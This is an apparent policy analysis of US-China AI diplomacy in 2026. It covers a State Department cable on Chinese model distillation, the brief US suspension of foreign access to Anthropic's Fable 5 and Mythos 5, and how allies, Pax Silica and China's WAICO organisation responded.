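A warning from an American embassy could in theory affect the trade secret claim. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect secrets even from third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone had obtained them dishonestly. A company that had heard the cable's message would find it harder to claim it didn't know. But a warning that named DeepSeek without identifying which of its models contained American secrets would be weak evidence of knowledge. A foreign ministry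 could also usually claim immunity from a lawsuit in an American court.

Washington could put more pressure on third countries through sanctions, which don't require a court to find that theft occurred. The House bill would have allowed penalties for breaking a company's terms, so the government would not have had to prove a trade secret claim. So far, no court is known to have upheld an accusation of theft over distillation.

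### The Trump–Xi meetings

Before the May summit, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed Kratsios's memo among the moves by the administration's China hawks that undercut the case for better relations. On 14 May, the day of the leaders' talks, Anthropic published a paper warning that Chinese laboratories could use large-scale distillation to stay within months of American ones.

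Neither government's public account suggests that the leaders discussed it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, found little sign of progress on the main technology disputes. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but the United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS wrote its analysis.

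Trump told reporters on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Bessent described a plan to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments could support that aim without settling what their companies were doing to each other. The two governments had held one earlier AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, but never arranged a second after Trump returned to office.

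By July the dispute was harder to avoid. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, and Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The Chinese commerce ministry mentioned the planned dialogue in both of its statements. In its September statement, it threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

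A week before the visit, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) called distillation a flashpoint between the two countries. Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Before the meeting, he told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that he expected to discuss "both open and closed weight models", shared risks, and how to avoid a split between the two countries' systems. The discussion of models could have included distillation, since the American complaint is that Chinese laboratories use closed American models to improve open Chinese ones. Afterwards he said only that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

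At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. An incident channel would not settle whether DeepSeek or Moonshot had broken any rules, or what Washington could do about it, though the leaders may have discussed distillation privately.

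## How other governments responded, April to June 2026

### No public replies

No government other than China's appears to have responded publicly to the cable. This is most certain for sources in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. A remark to a newspaper or a parliamentary committee in continental Europe, South-East Asia, the Gulf or Brazil could more easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest thing to a direct question about the cable came in the British parliament more than six months later. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, asked in a written question whether American officials had raised security concerns about DeepSeek before 20 October (UK Parliament, *DeepSeek*, 2026). Washington published an order banning DeepSeek from federal agencies on that date, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Camrose set no starting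 date, so his question also covered any conversation after the April cable.

Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 25 November that the government "does not comment on the detail of confidential discussions with international partners". He added that the two countries regularly discussed national security and technology, including AI, and that the government was monitoring possible security risks from AI and would act where necessary. Wood would presumably have given the same answer whether an American diplomat had delivered evidence in April or had not contacted the government at all. Even a "no" would have left some doubt, because Camrose asked about security concerns and an embassy might have presented distillation as theft.

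No close ally seems to have repeated the warning in its own name, though one that wanted to please Washington could have done so. Silence from so many governments is slightly more informative than silence from one, but some may still have passed the warning on to the officials who buy their software.

### Restrictions that came before the cable

Many governments had already restricted DeepSeek, but for other reasons and mostly in early 2025. Taiwan was among the first. On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release, its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government departments not to use DeepSeek's service, the Taipei Times reported. The ministry explained in *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* that it was worried about data crossing the border and leaking. It relied on 2019 principles for products that endanger national cyber security. These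 principles bind central and local agencies, public schools and state-owned enterprises, and ministries must also make sure that operators of critical infrastructure comply.

By 6 February 2025, South Korea had blocked DeepSeek on official devices, after Australia and Taiwan (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). South Korea's privacy regulator then halted new downloads by the public, complaining that the app was not transparent about passing data to third parties and might collect too much personal information. People in South Korea could still open DeepSeek's website, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. Authorities in France, Italy and Ireland were also looking into how the company handled personal data.

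| Government | Date | Scope | Stated reason | Does the reason apply to a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek in government bodies, public schools, state enterprises and critical infrastructure | Data sent abroad; leaks | Mostly not |
| South Korea | February 2025 | New downloads of the DeepSeek app | Unclear data transfers; excessive collection | No |
| Taiwan | November 2025 | Chinese AI applications in all government agencies | Cybersecurity risks; propaganda and disinformation | Partly |

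Taiwan's second measure came closest to anticipating the cable. In November 2025 Isabel Hou, the deputy digital minister, told legislators that government agencies could not use any Chinese AI application, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had examined five of them, including DeepSeek, and reported that they produced propaganda favourable to the Chinese Communist Party. The bureau's complaint was about the applications' answers, so it would also apply to a model run on a government's own servers. It resembles the cable's warning about neutrality, but the bureau was objecting to Chinese political influence rather than to anything the developers had taken from American models.

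Hou also told legislators that a wider ban on Chinese generative AI was an option within the limits of the law. If Taiwan had adopted such a ban after April and cited the theft of American capabilities as the reason, that would have been good evidence that the cable had an effect. No government appears to have taken such a step by the end of June, although a ministry can change its software rules internally without telling the public.

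The earlier bans also make any effect of the cable harder to see. A government that barred its officials from using DeepSeek in 2025 had little left to restrict on official devices in 2026, so a response to the cable would have had to be something new, such as a rule on self-hosted copies or on models from Moonshot and MiniMax. There was still plenty of use to restrict outside government. Dawn noted in its report on the cable that DeepSeek's models were consistently among the most popular on international platforms for open models.

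Washington's restraint gave other governments a reason to wait. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* on 17 June that a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A smaller country that imposed its own ban would have risked similar friction with China.

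### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, seven weeks after the cable, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. It offered Mythos 5 to selected partners to look for security flaws in their own systems.

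The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but left its older models running. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, especially when a single corporate account might serve staff of many nationalities.

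The concern was hacking rather than distillation. The Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken one of Anthropic's models, Arab News reported. Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic badly wanted the order lifted, which may have shaped its account, but the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time.

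The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters to chip companies, usually about named customers in China. The article called the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of American allies.

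Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later letter ending the restrictions supports this reading. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, or for a "deemed export", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In American export law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so a rule about exports could stop a French engineer in San Francisco from using a model on an American server. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer stays within one foreign country.

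The government relaxed the controls in two steps. In late June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The German broadcaster DW described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. The company restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

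In early July, Mythos 5 was still available only to the original participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, and India was asking to join. In *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, Gupta (2026) attributed the limited access to export restrictions that Washington had kept in place. But Lutnick's letter had removed the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, so the remaining limits may have come from the programme's own rules or from an informal understanding between Anthropic and the government.

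The order weakened the case that the cable was meant to support. American diplomats had warned foreign customers about the risks of models built on stolen American capabilities, and the obvious alternative was to buy from the American companies directly. In June those customers learned that Washington could take away an American model within hours, without explaining why publicly or exempting allies. A ministry running DeepSeek's V4 on its own servers faced the security and censorship problems that testers had measured, but it did not risk losing the model to an order from Washington.

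The order may have been a one-off. The Trump administration had otherwise been reluctant to restrict exports of American models, and had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a broader Biden-era export rule. Just Security's article noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. But foreign customers had no published standard for judging whether OpenAI or Google might face a similar order.

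### Brussels

The European Commission reacted within two days. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. At first there was little practical difference in how Americans and foreigners were treated, because Anthropic had cut off both. That changed when Washington let American cybersecurity firms regain access to Mythos 5 before anyone else.

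On Monday 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She said the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for the swift adoption of a package the Commission had presented earlier that month, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. The package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to it.

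The Commission had drawn up these plans before the order, but the order gave Virkkunen a new argument for passing them. Europeans had already worried that President Trump might use American cloud services as a "kill switch". The Commission estimates that non-EU companies provide more than 80 percent of the EU's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

The package is also directed at Asian technology, which makes it harder to claim that the order pushed Europe towards China. A European agency that followed the package would prefer a European supplier to both OpenAI and DeepSeek. Washington still disliked it. On 5 June Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, told a conference that the United States was "in an AI war with China" and that an American victory was important for Western civilisation. He worried that Europe was trying to decouple from American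 technology, and argued that it was too far behind to catch up alone, according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026).

As Dawn reported it, Puzder warned in his speech that a victorious China might use its technological lead to coerce Europe economically. An ambassador might have used such an occasion to repeat the cable's warning in public, but the argument Puzder made doesn't depend on how Chinese companies built their models. It is also open to the reply Virkkunen gave ten days later, since a government worried about economic coercion would have reason to avoid depending too heavily on any foreign supplier.

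### Singapore, India and Britain

Singapore's government was calmer. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models, how the government would protect that access from further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier the country could accept being. Singapore's digital ministry replied on 7 July that frontier models were helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses made up a small part of demand (MDDI, 2026). It said capable models were already available for most work in industry, government and research.

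The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access to the best models. It advised being "realistic" about this and making the most of the models that remained accessible. It also promised partnerships with several providers so that Singapore could choose among them. It did not say how large a lag it would accept, and it did not rule out Chinese providers.

An official who reasoned this way could accept the cable's warning about performance and still find V4 good enough for most purposes. This reasoning would not address the cable's warnings about safeguards and neutrality.

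India had more to lose, since it was Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates. Its electronics and information technology ministry began testing critical government software with other models. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, estimated that these had around 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability, though it is unclear how the ministry measured this. According to Gupta, Krishnan said India would keep seeking access to Mythos but "cannot wait for that process". The ministry also sped up work on India's own models.

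Gupta reported that some Indian companies were increasingly evaluating Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on Indian servers and adapt freely. The cable's list of companies did not include the models' developers, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the Indian firm AI&Beyond, told Gupta that such models could be much cheaper to run, but that Washington might see their widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal. Companies that switched were unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retrain and get regulatory certification again. An interruption of less than three weeks could therefore affect sales for longer. Gupta gave no figures for how many companies had switched, and evaluating a model commits a company to much less than relying on it does.

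Some Indian advisers wanted less American technology, but others wanted predictable rules for access to it. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, thought India should ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least a transparent system for trusted partners. Bindra wanted published eligibility tiers, because case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining tool. The United States could grant predictable rules without changing its complaint against DeepSeek.

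A British parliamentary committee criticised the American restrictions in a report, arguing that they showed how a foreign power could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee's report doesn't establish what the British government thought.

Several former American officials expected China to benefit. Saif Khan, who had advised the commerce secretary on emerging technologies, predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, compared China's approach to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, because China could offer models together with infrastructure at little or no cost. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reported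 both remarks in late June, soon after the order. Khan and Weinstein knew the policy well, but data on later use would be better evidence than their forecasts.

### The Pax Silica summit

The order was still in force when the State Department opened a summit of its AI and supply-chain grouping, Pax Silica, in Washington on 25 June. The department had launched the group in December 2025 to reduce its members' dependence on vulnerable supply chains, especially China's. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* described Pax Silica as the first time countries had organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets.

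The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined the initiative in January. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, announced nine more parties, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Much of the programme concerned moving physical goods. Helberg announced $50 million for a system to speed up shipments for the AI industry, and plans for an economic zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

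At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement. Helberg presented it as a shared commitment on AI for the years ahead, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to favouring growth over strict regulation of AI. The UAE Embassy in Washington listed the main commitments as policies that support innovation, private research and development, and resilient technology supply chains.

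Neither summary mentions distillation, which suggests that it was not one of the main commitments, though the full text may include a minor clause on it. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a government agreed with the cable. A country could support light regulation and secure chip supplies without having a view on how MiniMax trained its models. It could also cite the commitment to light regulation as a reason not to restrict cheap Chinese models.

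India raised the suspension of Anthropic's models at the summit. Its officials asked the United States to promise not to abruptly cut off AI technology that public services and long-term projects depended on. American officials assured India that it would keep its access, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). But Krishnan's ministry was still building its own alternatives in July, and Indian officials told Gupta that domestic capability could no longer depend on foreign approval.

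The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on the first day of the summit, ten days after Virkkunen's appeal for technological sovereignty. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists the reasons as secure silicon supply chains, coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. These aims are compatible with wanting European suppliers for sensitive contracts, since Europe needs imported chips and minerals to build its own AI industry. Helberg saw more of a conflict, and in the week of the summit he dismissed digital sovereignty, meaning the effort to build domestic AI infrastructure, as "synchronized mediocrity".

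The UAE also wanted both American technology and room to make its own decisions. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that the country sought "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He argued that the United States needed its technology to be used around the world to keep its economic position and even its national security. Asked what decisions like the Anthropic order would mean for that goal, he said it was "too early to tell".

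## Pressure on partners to choose a side, July to September 2026

In April the State Department warned other governments about certain Chinese models. On 16 July, Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By August the State Department was drafting a letter telling its partners not to join WAICO.

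### Kimi K3

K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, previously the largest open-weight model. Customers could use K3 online immediately. Moonshot AI promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July, and it published them that day.

Americans worried because K3 came close to their best models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text on Arena, where rankings are based on users' votes, while costing roughly 40 percent less. British and American government testers soon found it well behind the leading models at hacking. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, used K3 to argue against regulating American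 AI, saying other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

K3 was harder to run than earlier Chinese models. Moonshot AI says it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the computer must still hold all of them in memory. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can store. A ministry that wanted its own copy would need a server with many advanced chips, and American companies design almost all of those. Chris McGuire, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this point to Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He added that Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, more than the price of some versions of the American flagship models.

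### The accusation against Moonshot

Michael Kratsios named no company in his April memo, but on 22 July he wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused the company of acquiring servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying.

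Kratsios's accusation was more specific than anything Reuters had quoted from the cable, because he named both the student model and the teacher model. But nobody could confirm it from K3's weights, which don't show what data or chips Moonshot used.

The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June under the Commerce Department's order, and restored it on 1 July, which left about 18 days of public access before K3's launch. Moonshot almost certainly needed months to train a model of K3's size, so unless it got access to Fable earlier, it could have used Fable's answers only near the end of training. The accusation is plausible because a competitor's answers are most useful at that stage, but distilling Fable can't explain how Moonshot built most of K3.

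McGuire cited two further signs of distillation: K3 often identified itself as Claude, and its language resembled Fable's. Self-identification is weak evidence, as it was for DeepSeek's V3. The resemblance could be better evidence, because few of Fable's answers can have been online before July. But Fable probably writes much like older Claude models, whose answers had been online for years.

On the day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, Axios reported. The two statements don't conflict, since they concern different companies' models. But OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek of distillation in February, was not ready to make the same claim about every strong Chinese release.

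Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks". Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was already investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An administration official told Schwartz that talks about putting Moonshot on the list were only preliminary.

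### Kratsios's two kinds of distillation

Kratsios wrote that "legitimate AI distillation" of smaller, more efficient models had a vital role in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" intended to steal American technology was unacceptable. He had made a similar distinction in April, but it had become more important politically by July because American companies were themselves adopting open-weight models. That week 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated banning them.

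The American distinction clearly separates a laboratory that distils its own large model from a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names, but many cases fall in between. Suppose a start-up in Jakarta pays for Claude in its own name and trains a small commercial chatbot on 50,000 of the answers, against Anthropic's terms. Kratsios's wording would not seem to cover this, because the start-up hid nothing and used a modest number of answers. The House bill would cover it, because the start-up broke the terms. A foreign government that wanted to enforce the distinction would have to know which test to apply.

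McGuire proposed going much further by banning American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies or hosting their models. He also proposed export controls to stop anyone in the world from running Chinese models on American AI chips. The controls would have affected third countries directly, because a ministry running K3 on Nvidia chips could have broken American rules without ever dealing with Moonshot. The administration had not adopted the idea. In July it was accusing a company and threatening penalties at home, but it still had not publicly demanded anything of other governments.

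### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead on AI rules would have had little traction without impressive models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was on display at the conference where President Xi Jinping presented the organisation.

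Counts of WAICO's members differ because countries kept joining:

- The founding agreement had 29 signatories on 16 July, and this figure includes China.
- Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This made 37.
- By mid-August there were 38, according to a South China Morning Post count in The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

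SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Serbia. Some reports count Turkmenistan as a founder, but it is not on the list.

A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The organisation says any state may join. SESEC describes three priorities: helping members build their AI skills and technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. These were still plans in mid-July, when WAICO was settling its leadership.

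A country did not obviously need to join WAICO to get what China was offering. Anyone can download Kimi K3. China has also promised about 5,000 training places, but Chatham House reports that China plans to provide them through other groupings, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and BRICS. ASEAN's members include Singapore and the Philippines, which are both in Pax Silica. WAICO membership itself mainly brings goodwill in Beijing and a vote on the organisation's decisions, and both could become more valuable if WAICO starts to set technical standards.

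Countries that relied on China's offer of open access also ran the risk that Beijing would restrict future models. Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights, according to Financial Times reporting that Chatham House cites.

### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. Its central demand was that countries signing the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, not belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft described signing as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged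 governments to "choose deliberately".

The draft named neither China nor WAICO. An American official was more direct, anonymously telling Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways" and that it was difficult to see a country as a trusted partner if it joined an initiative China had designed to advance a competing vision. Leaving China out may have been ordinary tact. It also let the department avoid openly demanding that friendly governments reject Beijing, weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

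The demand did not fit all of its addressees. The AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories, but only about 25 governments and organisations had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which is non-binding. The remaining addressees had agreed only to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, so the draft described the obligations of a group they had not joined. The department had published the list of signatories in June, MLex reported. Pax Silica's members included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to The National, so its terms also mattered in Europe.

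The letter also marked a change in tone. In January Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, had said he was not interested in a "purity test" for members' dealings with China, because by that standard "you would quickly run out of friends". *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) contrasts this remark with the draft. However, WAICO did not exist in January, and Helberg could have thought it acceptable to trade with China but not to join its AI organisation.

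There is no public sign that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first, and the department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), an article by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for Central Asia, reported that the letter was still unsent on 7 September. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. No later report of the letter, or of a milder version, seems to have appeared.

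Diplomats could have delivered the message orally. Azattyq Asia repeats a Cronos.Asia report that Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's membership of both groups. But the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the United States Discussed Prospects for Developing an Enhanced Strategic* (2026) dates Kapur's meeting with the foreign minister to 12 August, two days before the Reuters story. Cronos.Asia may have got the date wrong, or Kapur may have visited twice. The official account describes talks on cooperation and partnership, as such accounts usually do, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that Kapur expressed concern.

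### How the letter relates to the cable

The State Department wrote both the cable and the letter to 35 governments about AI. The cable said the April conversations should prepare for "potential follow-up and outreach", and the letter would be a kind of outreach. Some of the same officials were involved in both disputes. Kratsios, who wrote the memo behind the cable, attended the Pax Silica summit that Helberg chaired in June, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In July Helberg publicly accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property. Reuters also describes one of Pax Silica's aims as reducing members' reliance on adversaries' AI models, which is close to the purpose of the cable's warnings.

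Nothing public shows that the letter was the follow-up officials had in mind in April. The quoted passages do not mention distillation, DeepSeek, Moonshot or any model, and the Reuters story does not mention the cable. The reported cause was Kazakhstan's decision to join WAICO, which the State Department could not have foreseen when it wrote the cable.

The letter concerned membership of WAICO, while the cable concerned the use of Chinese models, so a country could comply with one and not the other. Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and still install Kimi K3 in every ministry, and Singapore could join WAICO and still keep all Chinese models off government computers. Membership of either group is therefore weak evidence of which models a country uses.

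### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later. Its minister responsible for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both agreements, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry. Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning that it seeks practical relations with all the major powers instead of an exclusive alliance with one. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that it was still the only country in both groups in mid-September.

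The United States wanted Kazakhstan's minerals, and Kazakhstan wanted investment in processing them. Kazakhstan produced about 40 percent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). China, Kazakhstan's neighbour and one of its largest trading partners, was already further along in making deals with it. During President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Some involved Huawei and a planned data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt.

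Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the draft, but they kept working with China. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Around the end of the month Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with China's. He did not mention the letter, and praise for a Chinese initiative is to be expected in an interview with Chinese state media. Kazakhstan gave no sign of reconsidering Pax Silica.

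Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, thought Kazakhstan was unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China. He also thought much depended on whether Washington made technological alignment a condition of its wider partnership (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*). Uzbekistan, which had joined only WAICO, was more outspoken. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, told a forum on 24 August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, that China offered much cheaper open ones, and that "we would like to have access to both."

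### South-East Asia and the American allies

The table shows where several governments stood in early September. WAICO membership follows SESEC's list of the first 37 members.

| Government | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined 25 June 2026 | Founder |
| Singapore | Founder | Invited, undecided |
| Philippines | Joined April 2026 | Not listed |
| Malaysia | No | Founder |
| Indonesia | No | Founder |
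| Vietnam | No | Joined 31 July 2026 |
| Thailand | No | Not listed |
| Japan, South Korea, Australia | Founders | Not listed |

Singapore's position mattered most for the draft letter, because it had helped found Pax Silica and could become the second country to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Two members of parliament asked about this, and the digital minister answered on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other engagements with China and on AI, according to the minister's department, MDDI (2026). The minister added that comparing individual initiatives was "less meaningful" than looking at Singapore's overall relations with each partner. ASEAN had no common position on either group.

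The minister did not mention the draft, which had been public for almost four weeks, but rejected its premise. The US official had treated the two memberships as competing commitments, while Singapore considered each on its own merits. But the minister did not promise to join, and a government that wanted to avoid offending either power could keep considering the invitation for a long time.

In a 2026 survey by the research institute ISEAS, 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if forced to, up from 47.1 percent in 2025. In the Philippines, 76.8 percent preferred the United States. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society, cites these figures and sees Singapore's place in Pax Silica as a way to balance its trade with China against its security ties with America without giving up much. The Philippines got something more concrete,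 a 4,000-acre industrial zone, but Pax Silica still met with street protests there in June and August.

Malaysia and Indonesia both helped found WAICO, China's AI organisation, but each also had a recent trade agreement with the United States that covered critical minerals. A former Malaysian trade minister had said that neutrality included buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. According to Wong and colleagues, an Australian company is due to operate 170,000 Nvidia accelerators at a data-centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam from early 2027.

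Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired its restricted servers, had joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. If he was right, the most useful thing Washington could have asked Thailand for was help enforcing chip controls, and demanding that it choose between the two groups would not have secured that help.

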